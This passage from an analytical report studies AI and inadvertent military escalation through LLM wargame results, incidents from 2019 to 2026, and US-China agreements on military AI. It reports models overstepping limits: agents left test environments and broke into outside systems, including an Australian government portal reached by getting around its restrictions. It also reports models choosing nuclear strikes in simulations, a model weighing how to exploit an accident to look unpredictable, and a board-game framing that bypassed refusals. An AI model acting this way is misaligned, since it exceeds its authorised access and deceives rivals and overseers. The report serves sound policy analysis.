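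The paper gives 95% as the share of games in which nuclear weapons were actually used, but King's College London's summary, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gives it as the share of scenarios with nuclear threats. The figure counts games, not decisions, and the LessWrong post points out that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons or escalated further in at most 11% of its actions. The 95% also can't be compared directly with the much lower rate in the human wargame about nuclear command systems, because each team there faced the choice once or twice, while Payne's models faced it up to 40 times in a game.

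RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, describes a follow-up project with hundreds of runs of a war over Taiwan and a wider war involving Russia. The model received additional material (military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames) and had to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly. The simulated states tended to turn to nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the regional war, well before their survival was in doubt, and nuclear use usually stayed limited. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with people. This agreement is weaker support than it would be if the model had not received lessons from wargames.

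### How the models read a rival

Payne's simulation separated the models' public signals from their private actions. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. In the middle of the escalation ladder, its actions went beyond its signals 70% of the time, so its earlier record was no longer a good guide. Its opponents' record of recent turns showed this pattern, but they did not adapt.

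GPT-5.2's opponents made a more serious mistake when they expected it to keep holding back because it had not carried out earlier threats. In one match, its threats went further than its actions for many turns. Near the deadline, Gemini cited this record and forecast an all-out conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. In another match, Claude was comfortably ahead on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier threat, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve, and Claude lost when GPT-5.2 jumped to 850.

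As in the earlier worked example, a rival relied on an old estimate and pressed too hard, but here both models had information about the deadline. Gemini wrote that the empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast restraint. In the Korean case, American officials also discounted the warning they had.

The accidents were a test of whether a state can explain a mistake. A model could have used its public statement to say that it had not meant to go so far, but some models considered exploiting the mistake instead. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable, and that it could use this to its advantage. If a state's advisers see an accident as a chance to look dangerous, its rival has little reason to believe the state when it explains the next one.

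Nuclear pressure rarely made the other side retreat. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

Models seem to do better at assessing a real crisis from the outside. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested newer models with questions about the conflict with Iran after damage to the Natanz nuclear site in March 2026. The models generally rated nuclear threats as much more likely than nuclear use. But many underestimated how long a state under attack will keep its existing commitments, such as membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government advised by a model with that bias could conclude too early that its rival had abandoned restraint.

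### Models beside human experts

An older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), makes the most direct comparison between human players and language models. It gave the same game to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models, which simulated teams of players. In the game, small Chinese militia boats surround an American carrier group near Taiwan. The players first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfires and kills Chinese militia members, and the players must respond to China's reaction.

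GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did. The newer models matched the experts on fewer actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. In the first move, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and the two newer ones were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. After the misfire, the models differed from the experts and from each other without a clear pattern. Payne cites this study as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people, which overstates what Lamparth and colleagues found.

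Two other results matter more for anyone who would use models as advisers. The simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and making the simulated players pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A real cabinet might catch a bad idea because somebody objects. Oddly, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

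### One model in three games

Tests of newer models have produced such different results that the design of the game must explain a large part of them. Three of these tests included GPT-5.2.

| Study | Task | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state through a long crisis | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a state that loses if it is behind at the end | 100% of games |
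| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a written scenario | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Advise the only nuclear power in the last round of a board game | 93–100% of runs |

Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, with different real countries in the leading role, and asked every question five times. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. This looks like the traditional firebreak at nuclear use, with much less restraint just below it.

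Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used a much harsher test. The opponent has no nuclear weapons and can't retaliate, the prompt doesn't mention civilians, and the leadership expects to win. Launching is always the winning move under those rules, so a launch may show only that the model understands the game. The models that sometimes refrained are more informative. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing and film about the atomic bombings may have shaped the model's associations. Most of the other models launched nearly every time in any language.

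Two governments could therefore consult the same model in different languages and get different advice about the same act. Even one government could get different advice by asking the same question twice. In Jensen and colleagues' test, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when they advised North Korea (31% of answers) than when they advised the United States (10%). This difference may reflect real differences in doctrine, but an analyst who uses such a model to predict North Korea's behaviour should know about it.

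### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' escalation to their training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer works explain how to end a war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and express their doubts in private meetings that the training text doesn't include. This would explain why models use the language of Schelling and Kahn so fluently, but it doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.2, with the same training, was restrained in only one of Payne's two conditions.

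League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that AI players escalate because of how the game is set up. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that state's player to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

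They ran each version only a few times, and their game, unlike Payne's, had no set goals and no menu. They propose running one unchanging model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying only those two features. Until somebody does this, a nuclear strike in such a game is weak evidence of a tendency in the model itself. Jensen and colleagues did not vary the models' goals, but they checked whether their menu left out answers that models would otherwise give. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and mostly proposed combinations or conditional versions of the listed options.

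If the setting causes much of the escalation, users can change the setting. Elbaum and Panter reran a version of Rivera's game with one small model, Mistral-7B, and measured its average escalation score.

| Change | Reduction in escalation |
|---|---|
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Ask the model to plan how to balance its aims against the risks | 28% |
| Lower the "temperature", which controls randomness, from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
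| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 48% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 57% |

Making the model plan for de-escalation reduced escalation far more than telling it about escalation, which had little effect. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but their evidence is narrower than that conclusion. They tested one model, ran each version ten times and did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. The simulated world still became more violent over the 14 days, though more slowly.

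If one sentence can halve escalation, another can presumably increase it, perhaps without its author realising. Touchent found that an instruction to reason in English, which sounds neutral, raised Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93%. Rivals can't see these instructions, so State B could change what its AI advisers classify as provocative by editing a paragraph, and State A would learn of the change only from B's next response.

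The lack of real stakes is harder to fix. Payne suggests that the human taboo against nuclear weapons may rest partly on fear, which models may not share. Models may also behave differently because the scenario is fictional. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore show how models behave once the framing has bypassed a safeguard, though an armed force that wanted answers might bypass it the same way.

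Models also change quickly. Payne expected newer versions to replace all three soon, and within weeks other researchers were testing GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Old results are a poor guide to the next version. This is a problem for rival states too, because a routine software update might change the escalation threshold implicit in a model's advice to a state without anyone announcing the change or even checking for it.

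### Which links these simulations can test

Simulations are well suited to testing the first three links of the argument about unnoticed thresholds. Researchers can change one side's threshold through its briefing, control exactly what the rival knows, and compare the rival's forecast with what happens. The secret-missile experiment proposed earlier for human teams would need around 140 games to detect a difference in forceful responses. Models could play that many in an afternoon. But League and Dawson warn that repeating a game with the same model makes the result more precise without removing the model's bias, so the experiment would need several models and some human games for comparison.

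The accidents in Payne's study show that simulations can also examine the fourth link, how the offended side interprets an act. They show how a model infers intent, which matters if an intelligence staff relies on a model.

These simulations provide the least evidence about the fifth link. A model that recommends a strike doesn't have to persuade a cabinet or face an election, and a leader can ignore it. None of these studies measured how often officials follow such advice. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) comes a little closer. It put human players from NATO countries against a Russian team run by AI and found that the AI could put sustained pressure on them, but the model played the enemy rather than an adviser. A test of the fifth link would give human teams the same crisis, with and without a model's recommendations, and record whether the recommendations lead them to respond to acts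 they would otherwise have let pass.

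## Incidents from 2019 to 2026

Unlike in a game or simulation, leaders in a real incident face the consequences of their decisions. Few real incidents have involved much AI. The best documented concern drones that people piloted or that flew to a fixed point. In 2026 the public first learned of a language model nearly setting off a military operation, and of AI agents entering a government's computers without orders.

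### The Global Hawk and the cancelled strike

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. A ground crew was supervising the drone as it flew a planned route. AI played no known part in either side's decisions.

An analysis on The World, an American public radio programme, argued that the loss did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump said that day that a pilot on board would have made "a big, big difference". He still approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then called them off. By his own account, the attack was ten minutes away when a general estimated that it would kill 150 people, which seemed to him out of proportion to the loss of a drone.

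Losing a drone was enough for a president to prepare a strike, though no team that lost a Predator in Lin-Greenberg's wargame had recommended one. The Global Hawk cost more than $100 million, many times the price of a Predator, and Washington was already blaming Iran for attacks on oil tankers. The threshold for responding to the loss of a drone seems to depend on which drone it is and what has happened in the weeks before.

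An Iranian commander later said that an American patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard had been flying nearby and that Iran had chosen not to fire at it. If so, Iran had some idea of the American threshold and picked the target it thought Washington would tolerate losing. Iran was only narrowly right, because the incident might have become the standard example of inadvertent escalation over a drone if Trump had not asked about casualties.

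Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the Iranian-backed militia it blamed, and about a week after the contractor's death it killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most senior generals. This response fits the idea that a human death matters more than an expensive aircraft, but the comparison isn't clean because further attacks in the intervening months had worn down American patience.

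### Drones and jets over NATO territory

On the night of 9 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones flew into Poland, and Polish and Dutch aircraft shot some of them down. Ten days later, three Russian fighter jets spent about twelve minutes in Estonian airspace, and NATO jets escorted them out without firing. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025), an MIT News article, presents this as part of a worldwide pattern in which states respond differently to drones and piloted warplanes.

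These incidents show the pattern from the defender's side. NATO had to decide whether to shoot down the drones over Poland, and it could do so more freely if it expected Russia to tolerate the loss. Later that month, Russia's ambassador to France warned that shooting down a Russian plane would mean war, but Moscow issued no such warning about drones, which gave NATO some reason to expect Russia to tolerate losing them.

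The two incursions also differed in ways unrelated to crews. The jets crossed a strip of airspace over the Gulf of Finland and left, while the drones flew far inland and were of a kind that may carry explosives. A defender has more reason to fire at something that might be heading for a town. Even so, NATO members do not always fire at drones. A few days after the Polish incident, Romanian fighters followed a Russian drone without shooting it down.

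The drones needed very little AI. Russia's cheap attack drones and decoys generally use satellite navigation to reach coordinates entered before launch. Whether the incursion was deliberate was still open to dispute, because electronic jamming can push such a drone off course and there is no pilot to question afterwards. Trump suggested that it might have been a mistake, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it was not.

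Lin-Greenberg's book *The Remote Revolution* (2025) combines incidents like these with wargames, surveys and archival research. About 100 countries now have access to military drones. According to Dizikes's summary, real crises have followed the pattern of the wargames, with more frequent incidents but milder responses. Lin-Greenberg argues that drones therefore "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", and that many confrontations have stayed on those rungs instead of leading to war.

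Lin-Greenberg does not claim that drones prevent war, and warns of moral hazard, the temptation to take more risks when the consequences seem less severe. The book calls its predictions "probabilistic rather than deterministic" because a leader could use drones against a new kind of target and provoke a large response.

In the book, Lin-Greenberg thinks that if the U-2 the Soviet Union shot down in May 1960 had been a drone, the Paris summit would very likely have gone ahead, because Moscow would have been too embarrassed to admit that anyone had violated its airspace. That outcome is plausible, since the captured pilot made it impossible for Eisenhower to keep up the story about a lost weather plane. But the explanation is doubtful, because embarrassment did not stop Khrushchev from announcing the shootdown two days before he revealed that the pilot was alive, although the announcement was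 partly a trap for Washington.

The pattern also comes from drones that people control. Lin-Greenberg lists what happens when more of them act autonomously among the unanswered questions.

### Drones and missiles near nuclear arsenals

In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and on 7 May India fired missiles at what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan. Both countries then sent large numbers of drones across the border, which they had not done in their 2019 crisis. India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 in a single night, apparently to test India's air defences. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones. Most of the drones on both sides were remotely piloted or flew a set route, but India's included the Israeli-made Harop, which can find a radar and dive onto it by itself.

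On 10 May the fighting escalated beyond drone attacks. India attacked several Pakistani air bases, one of them close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan attacked Indian bases in return, and a ceasefire took effect that day. This sequence fits two explanations of the drones' effect. They may have delayed the attacks on the bases by giving each side something less serious to do first. Or they may have hastened them, because a drone that makes an air-defence crew switch on its radar helps prepare for an air strike, and the other side knows it.

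In March 2022 India had accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, which protested but did not fire back. India took two days to admit what had happened and at first blamed a technical malfunction, but in August it dismissed three air force officers for not following procedures. No AI was involved, but the episode bears directly on the fourth link in the argument, how the offended state interprets an act. Pakistan held back before it had any explanation, and the first one it received, a technical malfunction, was incomplete.

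Ukrainian drones have hit parts of Russia's nuclear forces during the war. In May 2024 they damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, an attack much like the ones Acton worried about. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks it had hidden inside Russia and hit bombers at several air bases. Ukraine said it had struck 41 aircraft, while American officials thought it was about half that many. Pilots flew the drones remotely, but the security service said software completed some flights when the signal failed.

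Some of those bombers carry nuclear missiles. Russia had also been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to destroy them. Russia's published doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if an attack would disrupt its nuclear response, but Russia responded by firing missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities, as it had done for three years.

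That supports Kroenig and Massa's view that leaders in this position have better options than nuclear war, but it only partly answers Acton. Russia keeps most of its nuclear warheads on land-based missiles and submarines, and it could hardly have mistaken the loss of one radar for the start of a nuclear attack by Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons. Moscow would have interpreted the same damage by American aircraft very differently. A planner who concluded from 2024 and 2025 that Russia will tolerate attacks on its nuclear forces could badly overestimate its threshold for escalation.

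### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed the episode that September, relying on four people who knew of it. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* give the sequence:

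1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the cargo was for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst did not notice the mistake, and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.
4. Commanders received the report, treated it as accurate and began planning to intercept the ship.
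5. Military aircraft took off, and armed personnel prepared to board.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship sailed on.

AI therefore produced the false claim and then made it look like every other report. The second step may have mattered more. A commander who saw a chatbot's answer might have asked where it came from, but the standard format suggested that an analyst had already checked its source. The error didn't require an advanced weapon or an automated command system. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) notes that CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

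In this account, the United States was mistaken about what China had done. Nobody misjudged where China's threshold lay, and American commanders presumably knew that Beijing would object to an armed boarding. The episode is therefore weak evidence for the first two links, in which a threshold moves and the rival doesn't know. It belongs with the fourth link, except that here the United States was the side that wrongly saw a hostile act.

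A false belief about the cargo could still have led American officials to misjudge the other government's threshold for escalation. They could have expected it to keep the matter quiet, as a government caught shipping nuclear components has reason to do. But if the cargo was harmless, that government would have had strong reason to protest, and perhaps to send warships to escort its next ship.

In 1993, the United States made a similar mistake without a chatbot when it accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships shadowed the ship, which waited at sea until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port. The inspectors found no such ingredients. That dispute lasted weeks, which gave diplomats time to arrange the inspection. In 2026, aircraft took off in response to the false report before anyone had rechecked the evidence.

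China responded with an angry protest in 1993 and might have done the same in 2026. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", and *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) treats the episode as one that could have ended in human extinction. A boarding would have led to war only after several more decisions, most of them Beijing's. But China is far stronger than it was in 1993, and armed Americans landing on a ship without permission could have killed someone. Biddle's other observation, that humans directly supervised the model throughout, is harder to dispute.

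Chinese state media covered the news calmly. Feng, writing in the Global Times, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who called for mechanisms to stop technical failures from turning into security crises and said these need not involve sharing algorithms or military models. But by then months had passed and the ship had continued its voyage unharmed, so the calm coverage is weak evidence of how Beijing would have reacted on the day of the incident.

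Early in the same war, an American missile hit an Iranian primary school and killed more than 150 people. Many critics suspected AI, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others who said people were at fault. Military Times cites a CNN report that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence that didn't show the school, and adds that officials had still not explained whether a human had checked the target. If Americans can't establish what role AI played in their own strike, an enemy is unlikely to do so while deciding how to respond.

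### AI agents in other people's systems

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' computers during training or testing. Nobody had ordered these intrusions. According to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026), two OpenAI models left a closed test environment and entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Anthropic found that its models had gained access to three unnamed organisations in tests that should have kept them away from real systems.

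The most important case for relations between states took place in Australia. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI asked a model to find out how much the Australian government spent on medicine. A health statistics portal did not provide the information, so the model got around its restrictions and reached private files. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the model had "scaled the fence". Officials found no evidence that it had seen personal information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

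| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the health statistics portal |
| August | OpenAI discovers the intrusion while reviewing its models' behaviour |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public government inbox that staff check once a day |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the intrusion public |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises |
| 1 October | OpenAI tells officials in New South Wales that a model had also obtained unpublished fire statistics from a state agency |

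TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) gives the June date, and ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reports the New South Wales case.

Under the usual rules of international law, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, an intrusion like this is not an act of the United States. A private company's conduct counts as the state's if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, or later adopts it as its own. None of that happened here. A state may also be at fault for failing to act, because the International Court of Justice held in 1949 that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends to computer networks. But if a government knows that its companies' tests keep intruding on systems in other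 countries and does nothing, its legal position weakens each time.

Australia treated the matter as the company's responsibility. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the government began a review. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI called the episode "a new kind of cyber incident" and admitted that it should have handled its response better. The incident did not lead to escalation between the two countries, and most cyber operations have not led to escalation either. But Australia is a close American ally and had no reason to think that Washington was preparing to attack it.

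If the model had instead entered the network of a Chinese ministry that also served the armed forces, Chinese investigators who traced it to an American company might not have cared much about the law of state responsibility. They would have known that such companies also work for the Pentagon. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Anthropic's Claude helped the US military sift data and flag possible targets in the Iran war. Beijing might therefore struggle to tell whether a Claude agent in a Chinese network was a test that had gone wrong or an American intelligence operation.

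Schuler reports that Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked user who had used Claude to gather public information on the positions of American naval forces. Identifying the model used in an intrusion, or the company that made it, does not establish which government was behind the intrusion, or whether any government was.

OpenAI's delay in telling Australia would have made things worse. It disclosed the intrusion 84 days after it happened, and had not known about it for about the first two months. If Canberra had asked in July, the company and the US government could both have denied involvement in good faith and been wrong. A rival that later proved such a denial false would have less reason to believe the next one. This is a problem for any agreement in which states promise to explain accidents quickly, because the state that has to explain an accident may be the last to learn of it.

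These intrusions are closer to accidental escalation than to inadvertent escalation, since no leader intended them. They could lead to inadvertent escalation if governments draw different lessons from them. For example, American officials might come to regard stray agents as a nuisance for companies to sort out, while a rival that has just moved its warning systems onto the same networks might regard the next intrusion as an attack.

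### What a record of incidents can show

In no publicly known incident did AI change a state's threshold and a rival escalate inadvertently because it hadn't noticed. Iran came close to crossing an uncertain American threshold when it shot down the Global Hawk, but AI played no part. The report on the Chinese ship involved AI, but no threshold had changed. To identify a case with every element, historians would need to know what one government privately regarded as intolerable, when that changed, and what its rival believed at the time. Governments usually keep such records secret for decades, as they did after the Korean War.

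The incidents that become public are an unrepresentative sample. The ship incident came out because four people talked to CNN months later. US Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The Australian intrusion came out because OpenAI reviewed its own models and Australia's prime minister chose to announce it. A government that found a foreign agent in its nuclear command system would probably say nothing, so the most serious cases may be missing. The public record may also exaggerate the danger, because people rarely leak stories about a chatbot correctly identifying a cargo or stopping a tired analyst from making a mistake.

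Even a complete list of errors would not show whether AI had made them more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts working without AI send commanders 10,000 reports a year and one in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, for a total of ten. If AI halves the error rate to one in 2,000 but lets the same analysts send 50,000 reports, each report is more reliable, but commanders receive 25 dangerous errors a year. Whether that leads to more crises depends on how many errors people catch in time, and faster work may leave them less time to do so.

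According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before the one about the ship, but did not say how many, or how often analysts make such errors without AI. An armed force could find out by recording which reports AI had helped to write, then counting the errors that later checks found in reports written with and without it. The US military may not be able to do this yet. Schuler reports that its organisations use different AI systems with different safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying their output.

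## What governments have declared and agreed

A government that discovers a false report or a stray AI agent has to decide whether to tell the country affected. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about such incidents. Until then, each had revealed only a little about its limits on military AI. Official texts record what a government has chosen to tell others, so they are good evidence about the rival's ignorance, the second link of the argument, but weaker evidence of how the government would act in a crisis.

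### What "human control" covers

In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to UN talks in Geneva on conventional weapons. It warned about "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and the escalation of conflicts (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). China also asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and to keep weapons under human control so that people could suspend them at any time. China described its fears but did not specify which American acts would provoke a response.

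Presidents Biden and Xi went a little further in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". By Schelling's standard this is a promising limit, because either a human decides or a machine does. But it covers only how each state makes its own decision, not what the other state should avoid doing, and it leaves out the warnings and analysis that leaders rely on. US policy since 2022 has been broader. It requires a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use, but would still allow software to draft the warning that the president reads.

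For other weapons, the United States and China mean different things by human control. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". China told the UN talks in 2022 that an autonomous weapon is unacceptable if it is lethal, runs without any human intervention, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can learn to exceed human expectations. State B's shore battery, which fires on its own but has an off switch, would probably be acceptable under China's definition, but an American lawyer might object to it. If both governments promised human control, each could believe that it was keeping the promise and that the other was breaking it.

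### Two accounts of one summit

Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Lonergan reports that American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. At the end of the visit, both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements.

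| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Chinese announcements, including Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), kept the term AI. 陈 (2026), in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, a report for China's state broadcaster, notes that Trump ordered the US government on 29 September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". American officials therefore presumably mean any AI system, and the difference in terms probably matters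 less than it seems to. But most researchers reserve "super intelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so a duty officer might reasonably doubt that the term covers a chatbot that makes a mistake about a ship's cargo.

The two governments also seem to want different things from the talks. According to China's account of the leaders' meeting, the two countries would jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and "AI must be kept under human control". The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports a similarly broad Chinese view of the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

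Neither announcement defined what counts as an incident, and the governments may not agree on a definition even in private. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what kind of notice each side would give. Lonergan points out that China sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. China could therefore regard many forged videos about its leaders as a serious incident, while the United States might consider them a matter for the companies that host them.

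The United States and the Soviet Union addressed a similar problem in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. They also agreed to do so if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that might create a risk of nuclear war. An officer could recognise most of these events without knowing their cause. An equivalent rule for AI might require notice whenever one country's AI system enters the other's military networks without authority, whoever built it and whatever its goal.

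Even a clear definition would have made little difference in the best-known incidents of 2026. The American officers who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship had no foreign victim to notify and strong reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI was slow to notice its model's intrusion in Australia, so the US government at first had nothing to report.

### What the November meeting produced

On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), the two sides were to share methods for testing models and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session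 of the dialogue that month.

It is also unclear whether the channel is operating yet. 陈 quotes Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society, as saying in early October that he understood it was already running. Five weeks later, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

The most specific result came from Bessent the day after the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries three versions of what the leaders had agreed:

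- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".
- No major military operation should start without a human being involved.

These are different limits. If B's shore battery fires at one uncrewed boat without human approval, it breaks the first limit but probably not the other two, because one shot is hardly a major operation. The third also allows a commander to approve an operation and leave every later decision to software. The word "major" makes the threshold a matter of degree, and each government can decide which of its own operations count.

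Bessent gave only the American account. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control, which fits Bessent's account but is much less specific. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

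Also on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and that Putin acknowledged nobody would be forced to comply.

Each government will read the other's promises alongside the other's military plans. Early in 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called for an "AI-first" fighting force. In September China's minister of state security wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. These statements are compatible with a promise of human control, but they give a sceptical rival reason to wonder how much control humans will keep.

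### What each kind of measure could change

Lonergan regards the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make a rival easier to understand. They are not arms control, because they would not slow AI development, change the balance of power or include any way to verify or enforce compliance. On this view, they would succeed if they prevented a misunderstanding. In the case of the disputed island, the main kinds of measure would work at different points.

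| Measure | Example at the island | Link it could break |
|---|---|---|
| Declared red line | B announces that an armed vessel within five miles will count as an occupation, with or without a crew | 2 (the rival does not know) |
| Notification | A warns B that it has lost control of an uncrewed boat | 4 (the offended state sees intent) |
| Hotline | A asks who ordered the battery to fire before it decides how to respond | 4 and 5 (the offended state responds) |
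| Agreed conduct | Both sides' uncrewed boats keep their distance and answer radio calls | 3 (the rival acts in the gap) |
| Limits near nuclear command | Neither side lets AI agents attack networks that carry the other's nuclear orders | 3 and 4 |

None of these prevents a threshold from changing. B's leaders could accept all five, secretly station missiles on the island, and not update their declared red line.

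A state can use either a notification or a hotline to tell a rival that an act was an accident, but whether the rival should believe it depends heavily on the timing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state A thinks 30% of intrusions by state B's AI agents are deliberate. A discovers an intrusion and calls B to complain. B would say it was an accident 90% of the time if that was true, and 60% of the time if it was false. After hearing this excuse, A should lower its estimate that the intrusion was deliberate only from 30% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.63), or about 22%.

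Now suppose B reports the intrusion before A finds it. B might do this after half of its accidental intrusions but only 5% of its deliberate ones, because reporting those would expose its own spies. The chance that the intrusion was deliberate then falls to 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.35), or about 4%.

Once A expects B to report accidents, however, silence looks suspicious. On the same figures, an intrusion that B doesn't report has a 45% chance of being deliberate, up from 30%. But B may have stayed silent only because the company that ran the agent hadn't noticed the accident. A notification channel between governments therefore depends on companies detecting their own accidents and reporting them quickly.

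### How the Cold War hotline performed

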